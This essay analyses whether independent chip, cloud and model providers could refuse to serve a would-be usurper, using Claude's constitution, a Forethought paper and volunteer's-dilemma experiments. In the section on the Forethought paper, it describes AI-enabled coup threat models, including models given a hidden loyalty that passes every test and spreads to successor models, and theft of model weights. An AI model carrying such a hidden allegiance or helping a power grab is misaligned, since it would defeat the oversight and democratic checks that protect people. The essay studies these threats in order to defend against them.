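# Can independent chip, cloud and AI model companies block an illegitimate seizure of power?

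## The question and the two opposing claims

Advanced AI depends on three kinds of company. Chip companies design the specialised processors that do the calculations. Cloud companies install those processors in large data centres and rent them out. Model developers rent processors to train an AI model, then rent more to run it for customers. Chips, cloud services and models are the layers of the AI stack, and a provider is any company that supplies one or more of them.

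Suppose a president who has just lost an election decides to stay in office. Many officials and soldiers will not help, so the president turns to AI to watch opponents, write propaganda, plan arrests and steer drones in their place. This requires chips, a data centre and a capable model, each supplied by a different company. Can any of these companies stop the president by refusing to supply its part?

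The president in this example is a usurper, and the plan is an illegitimate power grab, meaning an attempt to gain or keep power by unfair means, without accountability, and often in secret. A veto point is a company whose refusal would be enough to stop the plan. One claim is that three separate companies give a country three chances for somebody to refuse. The opposing claim is that separation makes the companies easier for the usurper to overcome, because each is weaker alone than the three would be together, and a state or an attacker can pressure, buy or break into them one at a time.

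### Who owns the layers in late 2026

Google is an integrated company, meaning that it owns several layers of the stack. It designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units or TPUs, runs one of the largest clouds, and trains the Gemini models. Structural separation, a rule that companies in one layer may not own companies in another, would split it up; no such rule binds it now. Whoever controlled Google would have most of what a usurper needs under one management. Even Google buys in some help, though. According to the investment site inter.capital, the chip company Broadcom will design and supply about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity for one of Google's customers between 2027 and 2031. (The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw.)

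That customer is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and rents its computing from others. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, dates from October 26. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reported that an amended version lists minimum commitments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic must pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it, but only as the clouds deliver it. Published totals for all of its computing vary widely. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, put future leases for computing and infrastructure at $417 billion, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the commitments at roughly $800 billion.

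Whether any supplier has a veto depends more on how the total is split than on its size. Google's share of the three-cloud minimum is about 44% and Amazon's about 40%, so none of the three holds half. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 according to inter.capital, and either side can end that contract on 90 days' notice. The deals cover three families of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's processors. Losing any one supplier would hurt Anthropic badly, but it would still have the others. Companies in the same layer that can replace one another like this are interchangeable providers, and one provider's refusal does not stop the customer.

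How quickly a customer could switch is less certain, because spare capacity is scarce. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes Anthropic's scramble for computing after unexpected demand for Claude. The shortage may be why Anthropic rents from SpaceX even though SpaceX owns the rival developer xAI, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes.

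The layers are also less separate than a list of company names suggests. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among Anthropic's investors. Google is Anthropic's supplier, part-owner and competitor. Google's managers can make their own decision about a suspicious customer, but if that customer were Anthropic, they would be deciding about a company in which Google has invested.

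### The many hands argument

The hope that a supplier could stop a usurper draws on an older observation that rulers cannot do much alone. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and is used in its training, gives a recent version. It says that people trying to seize or entrench power illegitimately have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply, and that when enough of them refuse, the attempt becomes difficult or impossible. Advanced AI could remove this check by doing these people's work.

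Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of the "many hands" that power grabs have required, and to refuse to take part, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic.

For the most flagrant cases, attempts to seize unprecedented and illegitimate control over a society, its armed forces or its economy, refusal is a fixed rule that no customer can switch off. Everything milder calls for judgment, and Askell and colleagues offer three tests of legitimacy:

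- **Process.** Fair methods include building better products, forming voluntary alliances and winning elections. Fraud, coercion, deception and getting round constitutional limits are unfair ones.
- **Accountability.** Power should remain subject to elections, courts, a free press and institutional oversight.
- **Transparency.** An action that relies on concealment is suspect, though secrecy is not always a sign of wrongdoing.

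The president who ignores a lost election clearly fails on process. A harder case is an elected leader who uses a valid emergency law to order the surveillance of journalists. The process looks lawful, but the order fails on accountability if no court can review it. Askell and colleagues write that laws may change in ways that make harmful concentrations of power more likely, and that Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them.

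Anthropic openly states that this safeguard has limits. The constitution covers its general-access models, but the company also builds some specialised models that do not fully fit the constitution. The fixed rule forbids Claude to take part in a power grab but does not direct it to prevent one. Claude could also contribute to one unknowingly if nobody tells it what a task is for.

The passage is about people and AI models. It does not mention chip makers or cloud companies, and it treats Anthropic itself as a possible wrongdoer whose requests Claude should refuse. The claim that companies are "hands" too needs its own defence, because a company differs from a soldier in relevant ways. An army has hundreds of thousands of soldiers and a usurper needs many of them, whereas Anthropic's main cloud contracts are with four companies, and a handful of executives make the decisions at each. A soldier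 facing a crowd can see what the order means, but a chip company cannot see what the processors it sold last year are computing today. A company also has shareholders, licences and government contracts to lose.

However, a large company has lawyers, money and a public voice, which a conscript does not, and its refusal withdraws far more than one person's labor. Its employees can also refuse or talk to the press, though how much they add to the company's resistance depends on how many of them it still needs.

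### The Forethought paper and its advice

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make that last point central to *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research organisation Forethought published nine months before the constitution. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts at the skills useful for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and ask why a usurper would still need anyone's help.

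Part of their answer is a rough calculation. They take an outside estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s, an Nvidia chip, which together perform about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI matched people operation for operation, the company could run between a million and ten billion AI workers around the clock. The range is enormous and the assumption is a big one, but even the low figure is the size of a large army.

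Davidson and colleagues then describe three ways in which such a workforce could remove a usurper's need for human support. AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader, for example because a head of state insists that military robots obey the commander-in-chief and nobody specifies what they should do when an order is illegal. They could also be secretly loyal. For example, a chief executive could have the company's AI systems build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models, which would build it into their successors, until an army deployed models that had the allegiance but had passed every test. Or a few people could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them to out-plan and out-hack everybody else. The three reinforce one another, since exclusive access to a strong model makes it easier to hide a loyalty in the next one.

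The many hands argument for companies rests on another implication of the calculation. An AI workforce runs on chips, so a ruler who no longer needs a million willing people needs a vast amount of computing power instead. That ruler depends on the suppliers who make the chips, house them and keep them running.

In a list of ways to distribute decisions, Davidson and colleagues recommend encouraging "vertical disintegration", or splitting the work of the AI stack among more companies. A note gives two examples: encouraging firms that specialise in adapting models and selling access to them, and discouraging AI companies from designing their own chips. They write little else on the subject, and don't explain how a chip company would learn of a coup or what it could then do. They think contracts between AI companies and governments that let either side veto a dangerous project are more practical.

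They also want armed forces to develop military AI with systems from several independent developers. This conflicts in one respect with the earlier advice, though it sounds similar. Using several developers protects the state from a single disloyal one, because a hidden allegiance in one company's model does not spread to the others. But if any of them can do the job, a government that has turned bad can drop the company that refuses and keep the rest.

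On chips, the industry has moved the other way. Anthropic said on August 5, 2026 that it was hiring engineers to design chips for Claude, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic builds custom AI chip team amid hardware shortages*. Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*, placed Anthropic alongside Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Google, and named Samsung as the reported manufacturer. Mullick (2026), in *Anthropic to develop custom AI chips for Claude*, reported that Anthropic will keep using hardware from Nvidia, Google and Amazon in the meantime. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, found that its filing also includes plans for its own data centres. The motives are cost and supply, and each step is ordinary business. If the plans succeed, Anthropic, the best example of a developer that depends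 on other companies, will depend on them somewhat less.

Google and Amazon were both expanding the supply of their own chips in November 2026, according to クラウド Watch's *GoogleとAWSがカスタムAIチップの提供を拡大 NVIDIA一強は崩れるか* (2026). Outside buyers are therefore getting more choice, which makes it harder for Nvidia, long the dominant seller, to block a seizure of power by withholding chips.

### The opposing worry

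If a provider refuses a usurper, the usurper can find another seller or turn to coercion, capture or theft. Coercion means making a provider comply by legal order, punishment or threat. Governments are well placed to do this because they make laws and are large customers, and some laws already require certain businesses to serve everyone. Capture means gaining control of a provider's decisions by payment, ownership, infiltration or hacking. Theft can involve copying a trained model's weights, the very large set of numbers it consists of. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without asking the developer.

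The worry is that each of these is easier against a small company that stands alone. If a developer refuses a government, a competitor may take the contract within days, and the developer may reasonably conclude that it has lost the business and prevented nothing. Both sides of the argument can cite Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon as a real case.

Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards while seizing power, and that a single centralised AI project could invest more in security and be harder for foreign adversaries to steal from. They still oppose centralisation, unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, because one project would be a single point of failure. They defend the safeguards partly by arguing that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would consider it only if they had a clear chance. That seems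 plausible for some usurpers, but it offers little reassurance about determined ones, and nobody knows how common each type is.

### Three kinds of usurper

Much of the disagreement comes from people picturing different usurpers. Davidson and colleagues consider heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies the most likely, and foreign adversaries a lesser threat. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson discusses coups by a country's executive separately from coups by a company, which is sensible because the two start with different resources.

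A head of state starts with the police, the law and public money, but may not own a frontier model or the data centres to run it. A general plotting from inside the state has a smaller share of the same powers. Any provider could block either of them by refusing service, but the person it refuses could coerce it, so seizures of power from inside the state are the hardest case for the many hands argument.

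The head of an AI company already controls the model. Refusals trained into it offer less protection in this case, since the same person may be able to order a version without them. The check has to come from inside the company or from its suppliers. The internal check may be weak. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust meant to oversee it. Structural separation should help most with suppliers. A chief executive who rents computing needs the cloud companies' cooperation and cannot jail their managers, and the law is more likely to be on the cloud companies' side. An integrated company has no outside cloud company that could refuse. Even a separate cloud company has to find out what its customer is doing before a secretly loyal model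 is running on an army's own machines.

An outsider, such as a foreign government or a criminal group, initially controls neither the state nor the company. It cannot give orders, so it has to buy access under a false name, plant or bribe an insider, or hack its way in. More companies give it more targets, but breaching one does not give it access to the others. A criminal group that steals a model's weights still has to find chips to run it, though a foreign state with its own data centres already has them.

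## Theory and experiments: when one company's refusal is enough

Whether a single company can stop a usurper depends on who else sells the same thing. If each layer of the AI stack (chips, data centres and models) has only one supplier, any of the three companies can stop the usurper by refusing. If each layer has three suppliers, nine companies might refuse instead of three, but they stop the usurper only if all three in at least one layer refuse.

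So when a separate company controls a layer, one more company could stop the plan by refusing to sell, but if a rival enters that layer, the usurper can try to buy from the rival instead.

### An argument about slowing AI

*Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, a short post by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, argues that this difference matters, though its concern is slowing AI down rather than preventing coups. In horizontal integration, competitors in the same layer merge or cooperate. In vertical integration, one company owns several layers of the supply chain, as Google does. AI Impacts wants competitors to merge but does not want any company to own most of the supply chain.

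The post describes a hypothetical chain of five companies, each the only one of its kind. One makes the processors, one writes operating systems, one collects training data, one trains general-purpose base models, and one fine-tunes those models for particular uses. If any of the five decides that AI is becoming frightening, it can hold up the other four, because they have no competitor to turn to. One cautious company in five is therefore enough, whereas in a fully integrated industry everything would depend on the caution of a single company.

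AI Impacts concedes that probably none of the five could stop development, because there is more than one way to make progress. This limit matters more for blocking a power grab than for slowing AI. A refusal that delays the industry by six months does slow AI, but a usurper who already has a capable model may not care about a six-month delay to the next one. The company that collects training data cannot block somebody who only wants to run a finished model, so a layer provides a veto only if the usurper cannot do without it.

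AI Impacts wants competitors to merge because rivals who believe they are in a race may take less care, but racing has little to do with whether a supplier refuses to help with a coup. Its point about bottlenecks does apply to coups. Separation creates a check only where a layer has little competition, so a country that wants the check has to accept something close to a monopoly in that layer. Competition law typically accepts vertical mergers and treats horizontal ones as the problem, which AI Impacts considers right for technology that is clearly good and wrong for technology that might cause a catastrophe. Monopolies look less attractive as a safeguard against power grabs, because the head of the only model developer would be an obvious candidate for usurper, and a sole supplier can also refuse a customer who has done nothing wrong.

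### Counting refusals

Some simple arithmetic gives an idea of the sizes involved. Let r be the chance that a provider refuses the usurper, and suppose for now that every provider has the same r and decides independently of the others. If a layer has n interchangeable providers, the chance that all of them refuse is r multiplied by itself n times, or rⁿ. The usurper gets past that layer with probability 1 − rⁿ and has to get past every layer. With n₁ chip companies, n₂ cloud companies and n₃ model developers, the chance of a block is

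1 − (1 − r^n₁) × (1 − r^n₂) × (1 − r^n₃).

An integrated company makes one decision for all its layers, so three integrated rivals block the usurper only if all three refuse, which has probability r³. Nobody knows the real value of r. The table uses 0.3 as its main example, along with a lower and a higher value.

| Who supplies the usurper | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One integrated company | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
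| Three layers, one supplier in each | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Three integrated rivals | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.51 |
| Three layers, three rivals in each | 0.003 | 0.079 | 0.88 |
| Usurper heads an integrated company | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usurper heads a model company; one outside supplier each of chips and cloud | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| Usurper heads a model company; three rivals each in chips and cloud | 0.002 | 0.053 | 0.76 |

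At r = 0.3, splitting a lone integrated company into three raises the chance of a block from 30% to 66%. Splitting three integrated rivals into nine separate companies roughly triples the chance, but only from 2.7% to 7.9%. Supporters and critics of structural separation could both cite this second result honestly, because the protection triples but the usurper still succeeds more than 90% of the time.

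With one company in each of the three layers, the chance of a block is 66%. It falls to 25% with two companies in each layer and to 7.9% with three, so adding the second company causes most of the drop. With a single chip seller, three clouds and three developers, the chance is 34%, and nearly all of it comes from the chip seller. If Google's and Amazon's chips become full substitutes for Nvidia's, the market will move from roughly the 34% case towards the 7.9% case, though customers would otherwise benefit from the added competition.

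The results are more encouraging in the right-hand column, where four companies in five would refuse. Even nine separate companies with plenty of rivals then block the usurper 88% of the time. The case for separation in a competitive market therefore depends on believing that refusal would be normal. If refusal is rare, the number of layers barely matters once each has three sellers.

Separation looks most effective against a power grab by the head of an AI company. It raises the chance of an outside block from zero to 51% if chips and cloud services have one supplier each, but only to 5.3% if each has three. If the model company makes its own chips and rents from a single cloud provider, the chance is 30%, which is the chance that this provider refuses.

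These figures assume that any provider can fully replace the others in its layer, but in practice providers may lack the spare capacity. Suppose each layer has three providers and the usurper needs the capacity of any two. Two refusals in any layer are then enough to block the usurper. At r = 0.3, the chance of at least two refusals is 22% in a single layer, and the chance of a block across three layers is 52%. The present shortage of computing capacity suggests that the chance of a block in the real AI stack may be between 7.9% and 52% under this model. But a usurper who wants to run a surveillance system needs much less computing capacity than a company serving millions of customers, and for a small enough job any one provider would be sufficient.

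### When companies decide alike

Companies do not really decide independently. They read the same news, answer to the same government and watch what their competitors do. Suppose half of all power grabs are blatant and half look like ordinary government business. Each provider refuses a blatant one with probability 0.55 and a disguised one with probability 0.05. The average is still 0.3, but the results change:

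- With one supplier in each of three layers, the chance of a block falls from 66% to 53%.
- With three rivals in each layer, it rises from 7.9% to 21%.
- With three integrated rivals, it rises from 2.7% to 8.3%.

Companies that share beliefs refuse the same blatant plans and miss the same disguised ones. This makes them less likely to block a usurper where one refusal is enough, and more likely to where every rival has to refuse. In the extreme case, where either every company refuses or none does, all these structures block the usurper 30% of the time and separation makes no difference. Companies do much worse than the averages when the plan is disguised. Three sole suppliers then block it 14% of the time, and nine companies with rivals block it in fewer than one in 2,000 attempts.

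The chance of a block also depends on which of the nine companies decide alike. If the three in each layer always decide alike but the layers decide independently, each layer behaves like a single supplier, and the chance goes back up to 66%. If instead each chip company always decides alike with one particular cloud company and one particular developer, and these three groups decide independently, they behave like three integrated rivals. The chance then drops to 2.7%, even though the nine companies are still separate. Google owns a stake in Anthropic, which also rents Google's computing, and ties like this between layers make a block less likely.

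Government pressure makes companies less likely to refuse, and it also makes their decisions more alike. If a threat halves each company's chance of refusing, r, from 0.3 to 0.15, the chance that three sole suppliers block the usurper falls from 66% to 39%. For nine companies with rivals, it falls from 7.9% to 1.0%, because halving r makes it eight times less likely that three companies will all refuse.

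### Why each company would rather another refused

So far r has been a fixed number, but a company's willingness to refuse may depend on who else could refuse instead. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann 1985) describes a game in which a whole group benefits if at least one member makes a sacrifice, and everybody loses if nobody does. The game fits the AI stack with one supplier in each layer because one refusal is enough to block the seizure of power. The company that refuses loses the contract and may be punished, while the others still operate in a free country and lose nothing.

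Holt gives a similar example in *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior*. Each major country on the UN Security Council may want somebody to veto a small country's proposal, but would prefer another major country to take the blame.

Let b be the benefit to each company if the usurper fails and c the cost of refusing, with c smaller than b. There are n companies. A company that refuses gets b − c, whatever the others do. A company that complies gets b if at least one other refuses, and nothing if none does. If each of the others refuses with probability p, the chance that all n − 1 of them comply is (1 − p)^(n−1), so complying is worth on average

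b × [1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)].

In a symmetric equilibrium, where every company behaves the same way and none would gain by changing, refusing and complying must be worth the same. If refusing were worth more, every company would refuse, and each would then wish it had left the job to the others. If complying were worth more, none would refuse, and each would wish that it had. Setting b − c equal to the expression above gives

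(1 − p)^(n−1) = c/b.

Each company therefore complies with probability (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that all n comply, and nobody stops the usurper, is that number raised to the power n:

(c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

When the cost of refusing is half the benefit, each of two companies refuses half the time, and the chance that neither refuses is 0.25. With three companies, each refuses 29% of the time, and the chance that none refuses is 0.35. With ten, each refuses only 7% of the time, and that chance is 0.46. It approaches 0.5 as the group grows. A company on its own would refuse for certain, because the benefit exceeds the cost, so the largest single increase, from 0 to 0.25, comes from adding a second company.

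In the earlier arithmetic, every extra sole supplier raised the chance that at least one company would refuse. When companies can leave refusing to one another, adding a company lowers that chance, because each one refuses less often and this outweighs the gain from having one more that might refuse. Diekmann points out that this equilibrium also leaves the companies very badly off, since each receives b − c on average, the same as it would get by refusing every time.

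The game has better equilibria, in which one company always refuses, the rest rely on it, and the usurper always fails. But the companies have to agree on which one will refuse, and each would prefer it to be another. Strangers deciding at the same moment cannot agree on this, but three chief executives who can call each other might.

Holt also shows that the payoffs affect the outcome only through the ratio of the cost of refusing to its benefit, so lowering that cost makes it more likely that some company refuses. With three companies, halving the ratio from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the chance that nobody refuses from 0.35 to 0.125. Merging two of the three companies while keeping the ratio at 0.5 cuts it only to 0.25.

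### What people did in the laboratory

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested both parts of the prediction, that each person volunteers less often in a larger group and that larger groups more often end up with no volunteer. Participants played for money in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12 and repeated the game 20 times. Everyone in a group received 1 unit if somebody volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did. Volunteering cost 0.2, a quarter of the 0.8 that each person gained from having a volunteer.

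The table compares the theory with volunteer rates from a later reanalysis of the data, *Application: Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma*. These rates come from a statistical model fitted to the participants' choices, not from raw counts. The last column is calculated from these rates, assuming people decide independently.

| Group size | Volunteer rate, theory | Volunteer rate, fitted | Nobody volunteers, theory | Nobody volunteers, from fitted rate |
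|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The experiment by Goeree and colleagues supports only half of the prediction. People volunteered less often in larger groups, but larger groups were less likely to end up without a volunteer, whereas the theory predicts they would be more likely to. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), a theoretical paper on how voters gather information, reports that experiments support the predicted fall in individual volunteering but typically fail to find the predicted fall in group success.

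Goeree and colleagues explain the result by adding noise to the theory. In their version, people usually choose the option that pays better but sometimes choose the other, especially when the difference is small. This moves everybody's volunteer rate towards one half. In a group of 12, it raises the rate from 12% to 20%, which is high enough that all 12 people will seldom decline at once.

Noise helps the AI stack less than it might seem to, because a stack with one supplier in each of three layers has only three companies that could refuse. Noise pulls rates towards one half, and the theoretical rate for groups of three is already one half, so the fitted rate in that row is the same. Those groups fail about one time in eight at either rate.

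Companies facing a coup also wouldn't get 20 rounds to practise. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia played once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. A volunteer secured €10 for everybody in the group and paid either €5 or €8. All 16 groups of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, but the groups of three did much worse. When volunteering cost €5, 31% of people in those small groups volunteered and 67% of the groups succeeded, close to the 65% predicted by Diekmann's game. At €8, 20% volunteered and 41% of the groups succeeded, against a prediction of 28%.

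The experiment's 31% and 67% nearly match the 0.3 and 66% in the earlier arithmetic for three sole suppliers. This is a coincidence, since nobody chose 0.3 with this experiment in mind, but the experiment illustrates what 0.3 means. Each group had three strangers, each of whom would lose half of their potential gain by acting, and a third of the groups failed because everyone waited for someone else.

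Holt reports more encouraging results for small groups from an older study, Franzen (1995). Volunteering also cost half the benefit in that study, and nobody volunteered in only 12% of groups of two and 7% of groups of three. The theory predicts 25% and 35%. But Kopányi-Peuker describes the study as a questionnaire that 203 people answered before Franzen sorted them into groups. There were eight group sizes, with about 25 people for each. Kopányi-Peuker's own figures for groups of three deserve more weight because they come from nearly 100 people at each cost level.

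Companies could also wait to see whether another company refuses first, which people in these experiments could not do. Kopányi-Peuker cites an experiment by Babcock and colleagues (2017) in which any member of a three-person group could make the investment within two minutes. Someone did in about 84% of the groups, more than the theory predicts, but in roughly two thirds of those groups nobody invested until the last moment. Companies that wait in the same way might refuse only after a usurper has had weeks of computing, which could be enough to seize power.

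### Willing and unwilling companies

The players in Diekmann's game would all rather refuse than let the usurper succeed. Real companies will differ from one another, as people in the laboratory did. Goeree and colleagues found more variation between participants than noise alone could produce, and tried two explanations. One was that some people may get a "warm glow" from volunteering, whatever it achieves. The other was that some may dislike volunteering when somebody else has already done it. Similarly, one company might value being known for its refusal, while another might see no point in being the second to lose a contract.

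The model in *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) also includes people who would never volunteer. The others are "moral", meaning that they value the good outcome more than what they must give up to bring it about. A person alone produces the good outcome only if they are moral, so the chance of success equals the fraction of people who are moral. A group is more likely to contain a moral person, but its moral members may leave the job to each other.

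Which effect wins depends on how common moral people are. Suppose there are three sole suppliers, and a willing company loses half as much by refusing as it gains if the usurper is blocked. If 10% of companies are willing, each willing company knows it is probably alone and always refuses, so the three block the usurper 27% of the time, against 10% for one integrated company. If 30% are willing, the three succeed about 65% of the time and the integrated company 30%. Beyond that, the three companies' chance stays at 65%, because each willing company becomes more likely to wait for another to refuse. The integrated company's chance keeps rising, and overtakes theirs once more than 65% of companies are willing.

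This lowers some of the figures in the first table. At r = 0.3, the 66% for three sole suppliers barely changes, but at r = 0.8, the 99% falls to 65%. If the cost of refusing rises to 80% of the benefit to a willing company, three sole suppliers never do better than 28%, so one integrated company with a 30% chance of being willing is slightly safer than three separate ones.

Campos-Mercade tested the idea in the laboratory. One, two or three people each had €10, and any of them could pay €3 to make sure that a recipient who had nothing received €5. Campos-Mercade classified those who paid when alone as moral, then put people into mostly moral or mostly immoral pools and told them which kind they were in. Moral people in the mostly moral pool paid less often when others could pay instead. As the model predicts, the recipient did better with one person than with a group in the mostly moral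 pool, but better with a group in the mostly immoral pool.

Evidence from outside this laboratory also fits. Campos-Mercade reviewed 80 studies of whether bystanders help someone in need. In 48 of them, a group was more likely to help than one person alone, and in the other 32, one person alone was more likely to help. The result switched at the point where about 80% of lone bystanders would help. Campos-Mercade later found, in *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect*, that people who needed help got it sooner and more often in larger groups, even though each bystander helped later and less often.

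The 80% does not apply literally to companies facing a head of state. Defying a government can destroy a company's business, which is far more than most people risk by helping a stranger in the street, so willing companies are probably the minority. If so, several sole suppliers should be more likely to block a seizure of power than one integrated company. Campos-Mercade similarly concludes that when few employees would risk retaliation for reporting wrongdoing, a group of witnesses is more likely to report it than a single witness. This applies directly to each provider's staff.

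Some companies may also lose more than others by refusing. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, showed that if each player privately knows how much it would lose by volunteering, the chance of success may rise and fall as the group grows, while the average welfare of its members always increases. The companies benefit from sharing the burden among more of them, but the chance of success is what matters for a country facing a coup. Amir, Machowska and Tian (2025), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, studied a version in which each volunteer loses less when others also volunteer, and found that larger groups can then be more likely to succeed. Whether this applies to refusals depends on whether a government finds it harder to punish three companies than one.

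Before a company can refuse, it has to discover what its customer is doing, and it can leave that job to others too. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* models people who put effort into finding something out. The effort may fail, but one person's success is enough for everyone connected to them. Adding investigators can raise or lower the chance that anyone succeeds, depending on how a person's effort affects their chance of success. A cloud company may screen customers less if it expects the model developer to screen them, and the developer may rely on the cloud company in the same way.

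All of this assumes that one refusal is enough. In a layer with interchangeable providers, a company that refuses suffers for it and achieves nothing unless every rival refuses too. Suppose again that the harm to a company from refusing is half the benefit of blocking the seizure, and ignore the other layers. A company that has two rivals and cares only about results should then refuse only if it believes each rival is at least 71% likely to do the same. With nine rivals, it needs to be 93% sure of each. If it thinks each of two rivals is only 30% likely to refuse, the chance that both do is 9%, and refusing isn't worth it. The 7.9% for nine companies is therefore probably too high, unless some companies refuse on principle.

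Kopányi-Peuker mentions one encouraging study, in which Murnighan and colleagues (1993) found that people volunteered more readily when the group needed more volunteers. But the scenarios were hypothetical and the students knew they would not be paid, so volunteering cost them nothing, whereas a company that refuses alone loses the contract to a competitor.

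## Theory and experiments: when separate companies can be picked off one at a time

A usurper can promise a company the contracts of any competitor that refuses, so that the company profits from the refusal. Diekmann's game leaves this out because every company in it wants the usurper to fail.

### A ruler who shares the spoils

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats respect for citizens' rights as a coordination problem. In its model, rulers respect limits only when it is in their interest, and citizens can make it so by resisting violations together. This is hard when the ruler wrongs one group and shares the gains with another. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui 2012) turns this model into a game with numerical payoffs that people could play in a laboratory.

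A ruler faces two groups, A and B. If the ruler leaves both alone, the ruler gets 6 and each group gets 8. The ruler can take 6 from a group, but half of it is lost, so the ruler gains only 3. The ruler may do this to both groups, or do it to one and give 1 of the 3 to the other. A and B see what the ruler has done and decide at the same time whether to resist. A group that resists loses 1 whether or not the resistance works, and it works only if both groups resist.

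| What happens | Ruler | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler wrongs nobody and nobody resists | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Ruler wrongs both, neither resists | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ruler wrongs A and pays B, neither resists | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Ruler wrongs A and pays B, only A resists | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Ruler wrongs A and pays B, only B resists | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Ruler wrongs one or both, both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Suppose the ruler wrongs A and pays B. If B stays quiet, it gets 9 whatever A does. If B resists, it gets 7 when A resists too and 8 when A doesn't. A self-interested B therefore stays quiet. A can predict this, and resisting alone would cut its payoff from 2 to 1, so A stays quiet too. The ruler ends up with 8 instead of 6, while the combined payoff of A and B falls from 16 to 11.

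A ruler who wrongs both groups takes a bigger risk. Each group then gets 2 by staying quiet, 7 if both resist and 1 if it resists alone. A group therefore does better by resisting if it thinks the chance that the other will join in is more than one in six. Both may resist, or both may stay quiet because each expects the other to.

If selfish players play the game once, it has three equilibria: the ruler wrongs both groups and neither resists, or wrongs A and pays B, or wrongs B and pays A. Leaving both groups alone is not an equilibrium. B could promise to help A, but A would have no reason to believe it.

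Weingast's remedy is to repeat the game with no fixed end. Each group resists every wrong as long as the other has always done so. If either group ever stays quiet, the cooperation ends and the ruler wrongs both from then on. B can now stay quiet and get 9 today and 2 in every later round, or resist and get 7 today and 8 in every later round. Staying quiet gains B 2 once but loses it 6 in each later round, so resisting is better if B values the next round at more than a quarter of the present one, which is not a demanding condition. However, the repeated game also has an equilibrium in which the ruler wrongs A in every round while B takes the money, and the theory doesn't show that the cooperative outcome is the likely one.

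In the AI stack, A and B might be two model developers, both able to do the work the ruler wants. The ruler cancels A's contracts and gives some of them to B. Anthropic's rivals were in roughly B's position during its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon.

The offer makes refusal harder to justify. In the earlier example, a company lost half as much by refusing as it would gain if the usurper failed, and a company with two rivals had to think each of them at least 71% likely to refuse before it was worth joining them. If the usurper also offers it contracts worth a quarter of that gain, the threshold rises to 87%. If the contracts are worth half of the gain, even certainty that both rivals will refuse would not make refusing profitable.

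All of this assumes that B can do A's work. If A is the only chip company and B is the only cloud company, the ruler can't hand A's orders to B, and A's refusal stops the plan without any help from B. The ruler could seize A and give B a share of it, but would then have to coerce A's engineers to keep working.

### Messages between the victims

Cason and Mui have run this game in several forms. In their first study, *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (2007), participants played it as a series of one-off encounters. When the two responders, A and B, could not communicate, the ruler left both alone only 7% of the time. When they could tell each other whether they intended to resist, that share rose to between 25% and 37%, depending on whether they did so before or after the ruler's move. The messages were not binding, so they should have had no effect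 among purely selfish players.

The 2012 study added repeated play. It recruited 378 new participants, all students at Monash University in Australia or Purdue University in the United States, and used the 144 from the first study for comparison. The instructions used neutral terms, with one person picking an "earnings square" and the other two picking X or Y. In half of the conditions, the responders sent each other a message, X or Y, after seeing the ruler's choice. The ruler could not read these messages. The table gives averages from round 21 onwards, when the players had some experience.

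| How long a group stayed together | Ruler wrongs somebody: no messages | With messages | Both resist when ruler wrongs one and pays the other: no messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| 8 rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |
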